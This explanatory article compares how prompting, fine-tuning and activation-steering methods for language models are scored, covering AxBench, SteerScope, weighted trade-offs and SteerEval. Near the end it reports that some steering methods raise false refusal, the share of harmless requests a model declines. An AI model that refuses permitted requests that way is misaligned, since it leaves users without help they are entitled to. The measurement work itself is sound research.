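Developers can steer a model by prompting it, training it or altering its activations in one of dozens of ways. The best method depends on which side effects the evaluator counts. A trained form of activation steering beats prompting on a common score that covers two side effects. But when researchers counted eleven side effects, no activation method had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage.

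### AxBench's overall score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, steered two of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, towards 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The models answered general instructions, and a judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: concept expression (how clearly the concept appears), instruction relevance (whether the answer relates to the instruction) and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

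overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. Suppose an answer about making tea is fluent and clearly mentions the bridge, but strays off topic. It might get 2 for fluency, 2 for mentioning the bridge and 1 for staying on the topic of tea, which gives an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

An answer that stays on the topic of tea and only hints at the bridge gets 1, 2 and 2, which also gives 1.5, so the overall score can't be used to tell a side effect from a weak effect. An unsteered answer that never mentions the bridge scores 0, and so does gibberish.

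The formula can produce only five values: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. DiffMean, which adds the difference between two average activations, had a mean overall score of 0.239. If this is an average over individual answers, at least 76% of them must have scored 0, because every other answer scores at least 1. The average doesn't show whether those answers lacked the concept, ignored the instruction or were unreadable.

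The judge is instructed to rate relevance by topic alone and ignore how informative the answer is, so a useless or false answer about tea can still get full marks for relevance when the question is about tea.

In the original comparison, prompting came first with an average score of 0.894. The best fine-tuning method scored 0.741, and the best activation method 0.543. Sparse autoencoders, networks that find features like those Anthropic steered, scored only 0.165. But Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, raised their score close to that of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, by selecting and labelling the features differently. So a method can rank low partly because of how it was set up.

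### Eleven kinds of damage

Yang and colleagues ran their tests of quality loss, which they call SteerScope, on the same two models. They compared 23 methods on eleven side-effect metrics, including relevance and fluency. To make losses on different metrics comparable, they divided each loss by the range of its metric's scale. For example, the loss is 0.2 if fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, and also 0.2 if the share of harmful requests that the model obeys rises from 10% to 30%. The composite side effect is the average of the eleven losses.

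A-PSR learns steering directions for every layer and adjusts their strength from word to word. With English prompts, it raised AxBench's overall score more than prompting did, by 0.947 versus 0.844 on the 2B model and 1.180 versus 1.028 on the 9B model. But its composite side effects were 0.11 on the 2B model and 0.12 on the 9B model.

AxBench's score does not measure most of this damage. On the 2B model, A-PSR lost 0.484 points of relevance and 0.068 of fluency, which together add 0.025 to the composite. On the 9B model, the losses in these two metrics add 0.014. The other nine metrics must therefore account for roughly three quarters of the damage on the smaller model and nearly nine tenths on the larger one. These shares are approximate because the relevance and fluency losses come from a separate test with 50 concepts.

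One weakness of the composite is that it doesn't show how side effects are spread across the metrics. A value of 0.11 could mean that all eleven metrics got slightly worse, or that two got worse by 0.6 and the rest didn't change. A developer might accept the first, but probably not the second if the two metrics concerned safety.

In the composite, an improvement on one metric also cancels damage on another, which is a problem because some damage can look like an improvement. A model that answers at random would lower the composite because its social bias score is near zero, and so would one that writes gibberish, because it is unlikely to give usable instructions for a crime.

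Even with equal weights, some metrics have more influence than others. A ruined model still gets about half the questions right on a two-option truthfulness test, so its loss there can't come near 1, whereas its fluency can fall to 0.

### Trade-off curves and dominance

AxBench reports each adjustable method at the strength that gave the best overall score. Yang and colleagues instead plot a curve for each method, showing concept expression against the composite side effect at every strength they tried. The curves generally rise because stronger steering brings out more of the concept but also increases side effects.

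One point on a plot of effect against damage *dominates* another if it has more effect and no more damage, or the same effect and less damage. Anyone who wants the effect and dislikes damage should prefer the dominating point, however they weigh the two. If one point has more effect but also more damage, neither dominates.

The written prompt has no strength setting, so prompting gives a single point. No activation method dominates it on either model, which Yang and colleagues accurately describe as activation steering failing to surpass prompting. But prompting doesn't dominate A-PSR either, because A-PSR makes the output express the concept more strongly.

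The table shows this for six of the methods on the 2B model with English prompts. LoReFT trains small edits to the activations, RePS trains a steering direction on pairs of better and worse answers, and LoRA trains a small number of added parameters.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.947 |
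| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 | 0.877 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.798 |
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 |
| RePS | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 | 0.633 |
| DiffMean | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.219 |

Prompting ranks above RePS and DiffMean because it has a larger effect and smaller losses. Among the top four methods, those that express the concept more strongly also lose more relevance, so they can't be ranked this way.

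A weighted score, such as the gain in concept expression minus *w* times the loss of relevance, can rank the methods. A-PSR leads prompting by 1.07 to 0.90 when *w* is 0.5, but trails by 0.83 to 0.85 when *w* is 1. The order reverses at a weight of about 0.95, so two evaluators who disagree only slightly about the importance of relevance can recommend different methods. On the 9B model, the order reverses at about 2.0, so A-PSR's lead there is less sensitive to the weight.

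No value of *w* puts LoRA or LoReFT first, although neither is dominated. Both lie below the straight line between prompting and A-PSR, and for any *w*, at least one end of that line has a higher weighted sum than a point below it. LoRA is still the right choice for a developer who needs a concept gain of at least 1.0 and a relevance loss of at most 0.35, because no other method in the table meets both conditions.

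Rewriting the prompt can also produce other trade-offs between concept and relevance. Yang and colleagues tried a blunter prompt that told the model to bring in the concept even if the answer made no sense. On the 9B model, this produced the largest concept gain of all 23 methods, 1.453 compared with A-PSR's 1.410, but relevance fell by 0.514 points. Part of that loss is arguably what the user asked for, since the prompt allowed irrelevant answers.

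### Other conditions that change the order

A-PSR doesn't always come first, even on AxBench's overall score. When the 2B model answered in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, A-PSR's lead over prompting shrank from 0.102 to 0.020. LoReFT, which was ahead of prompting in English, fell well behind it, with a gain of 0.694 compared with 0.846 for prompting.

The amount of training data also matters. With 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR had smaller gains than prompting (0.628 versus 0.785 on the 2B model, and 0.914 versus 1.062 on the 9B model), so a developer with few examples would do better to write a prompt. This test also used a different method of selecting output words, but prompting's gains changed little, so A-PSR's drop probably comes mostly from the smaller training set.

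### Do the weights on the eleven metrics matter?

The composite weights every score equally, so fluency counts for one eleventh of it and social bias, which has two scores, counts for two elevenths. To see whether the equal weighting affected the result, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. The table shows how often no other method had both more concept expression and a smaller composite side effect than prompting.

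| Random weights | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Every combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Mostly on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

Equal weighting therefore does not explain the result. An evaluator who cares about only one or two metrics is more likely to find a method that beats prompting outright, but this is still uncommon.

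The check varies the weights among the side effects but doesn't weigh total damage against the steering effect, so it can't show that prompting is better than A-PSR. A method that steered badly but did almost no damage, like the version of Llama3.1-8B trained only on orthogonality, could also pass.

The individual metrics rank the methods differently. Yang and colleagues found mixed agreement between these rankings on the 2B model and generally stronger agreement on the 9B model. The exception was false refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Its ranking correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others, so a method that scores well on most metrics may still refuse too many harmless requests.

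The methods also rank differently by loss of relevance than by loss of fluency. Among the 13 methods that raised the overall score by at least 0.1 on the 2B model, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.39, calculated from the published losses. DiffMean has the second-smallest loss of relevance in that group but the third-largest loss of fluency. For the 15 such methods on the 9B model, the correlation is about 0.29, so the stronger agreement on that model must come from other metrics or from the methods with little effect.

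### A minimum standard instead of a weight

Another option is to set a minimum for quality and compare methods only on their effect. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) does this for emotions and personality traits, reporting the strongest effect each method achieves while fluency and adherence to the prompt both stay above 85%.

The paper's own method, CCS, is meant to remove unrelated topic and style from the steering direction before it is used. On Qwen3-8B, CCS scored 80.1 out of 100 for emotions, ahead of prompting at 66.3. On AxBench's concepts, where the score was a harmonic mean, prompting was ahead on all three models, for example by 0.97 to 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B. The two comparisons differ in their targets as well as their scoring rules, so the rules alone may not explain why the ranking changed.

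A minimum standard is easy to understand, but it ignores damage above the threshold and treats any damage below it as disqualifying. If both passed, a method with 86% fluency and an effect of 71 would beat one with 99% fluency and an effect of 70, though most readers would surely prefer the second. Xenos and colleagues report that CCS keeps its lead over other activation methods at different thresholds, which makes that comparison more convincing.

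### Broad aims and exact wording

The ranking of methods can also depend on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerEval, a test with three levels of detail. For example, the model might have to express autonomy at the first level, express it through self-directed choices at the second, and use the word "self-authored" at the third.

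A judge model scores concept expression, instruction following and fluency, each from 0 to 4. The table lists these scores in that order for personality traits on Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Broad aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.45 / 3.86 / 3.72 | 0.79 / 3.90 / 3.72 | 0.05 / 3.97 / 3.65 |
| Prompting | 2.57 / 3.83 / 3.92 | 3.02 / 3.73 / 3.91 | 2.87 / 3.90 / 3.59 |
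| DiffMean | 3.16 / 3.28 / 3.63 | 3.17 / 3.38 / 3.49 | 0.05 / 3.95 / 3.59 |
| RePS | 3.15 / 3.10 / 3.63 | 3.63 / 3.22 / 3.94 | 2.34 / 3.50 / 3.13 |

A different method has the highest harmonic mean at each level. DiffMean leads for the broad aim (3.10, compared with 2.99 for prompting), RePS leads for the manner of expression (3.48 to 3.21), and prompting leads for exact wording (3.17, compared with 2.12 for RePS). The ranking of models changed in a similar way when requests specified a second attribute, with Qwen overtaking Gemma.

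For the broad aim, the steered model expresses the trait more strongly than the prompted one but follows the instruction less well, so a developer has to choose between trait strength and instruction following. For exact wording, RePS scores below prompting on all three measures.

DiffMean follows instructions slightly better than prompting at the third level, but only because it has no effect. The researchers searched for the strength with the highest harmonic mean for each concept, and for seven of the eight concepts at this level it was 1, the lowest strength in their results. When no strength produces the required word, a stronger setting is unlikely to raise the harmonic mean.

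With only eight concepts per level, the close results for personality could be due to chance. The decline with finer detail is much larger and appears on all three models Xu and colleagues tested. Averaged over all domains on Gemma-2-9B, DiffMean's harmonic mean fell from 2.76 to 0.07 and RePS's from 2.94 to 1.72, while prompting stayed around 3.0.

The choice of concepts may help to explain why prompting does so well on AxBench. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their list leans towards particular words and misses broader ideas. Activation steering might have done better on a list with more personality traits and fewer specific words.

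The scores also need more checking. Xu and colleagues compared 432 of the judge's concept scores with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.87. They did not do the same for instruction following and fluency, the two scores that measure side effects. For AxBench's judge, five people rated 30 answers each. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs, about the same as the correlation between one person and another, 0.57.

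### Changes that none of these rankings include

Ong and colleagues note that researchers usually check side effects on a small set of hand-picked metrics. Nearly all of these metrics measure quality loss. SteerEval uses personality, sentiment and language features as targets, but it doesn't measure whether steering one changes another.

A method could therefore rank first and still change a text's formality or tone without anyone noticing. Suppose a model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge answers a question about tea in slang instead of its usual neutral prose. If the answer is fluent, on topic and mentions the bridge, it gets full marks on AxBench. SteerScope's other tests don't measure style, so they probably wouldn't detect the slang either.

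Changes in length are even harder to detect because both AxBench and SteerScope stop the model after 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, when they score concept expression, relevance and fluency.

An evaluator could add these attributes with little extra computation, because the formulas for formality and reading difficulty don't require a judge model. The evaluator would have to let the models finish their answers before scoring them, since 100 words is too short for a reliable formality score.
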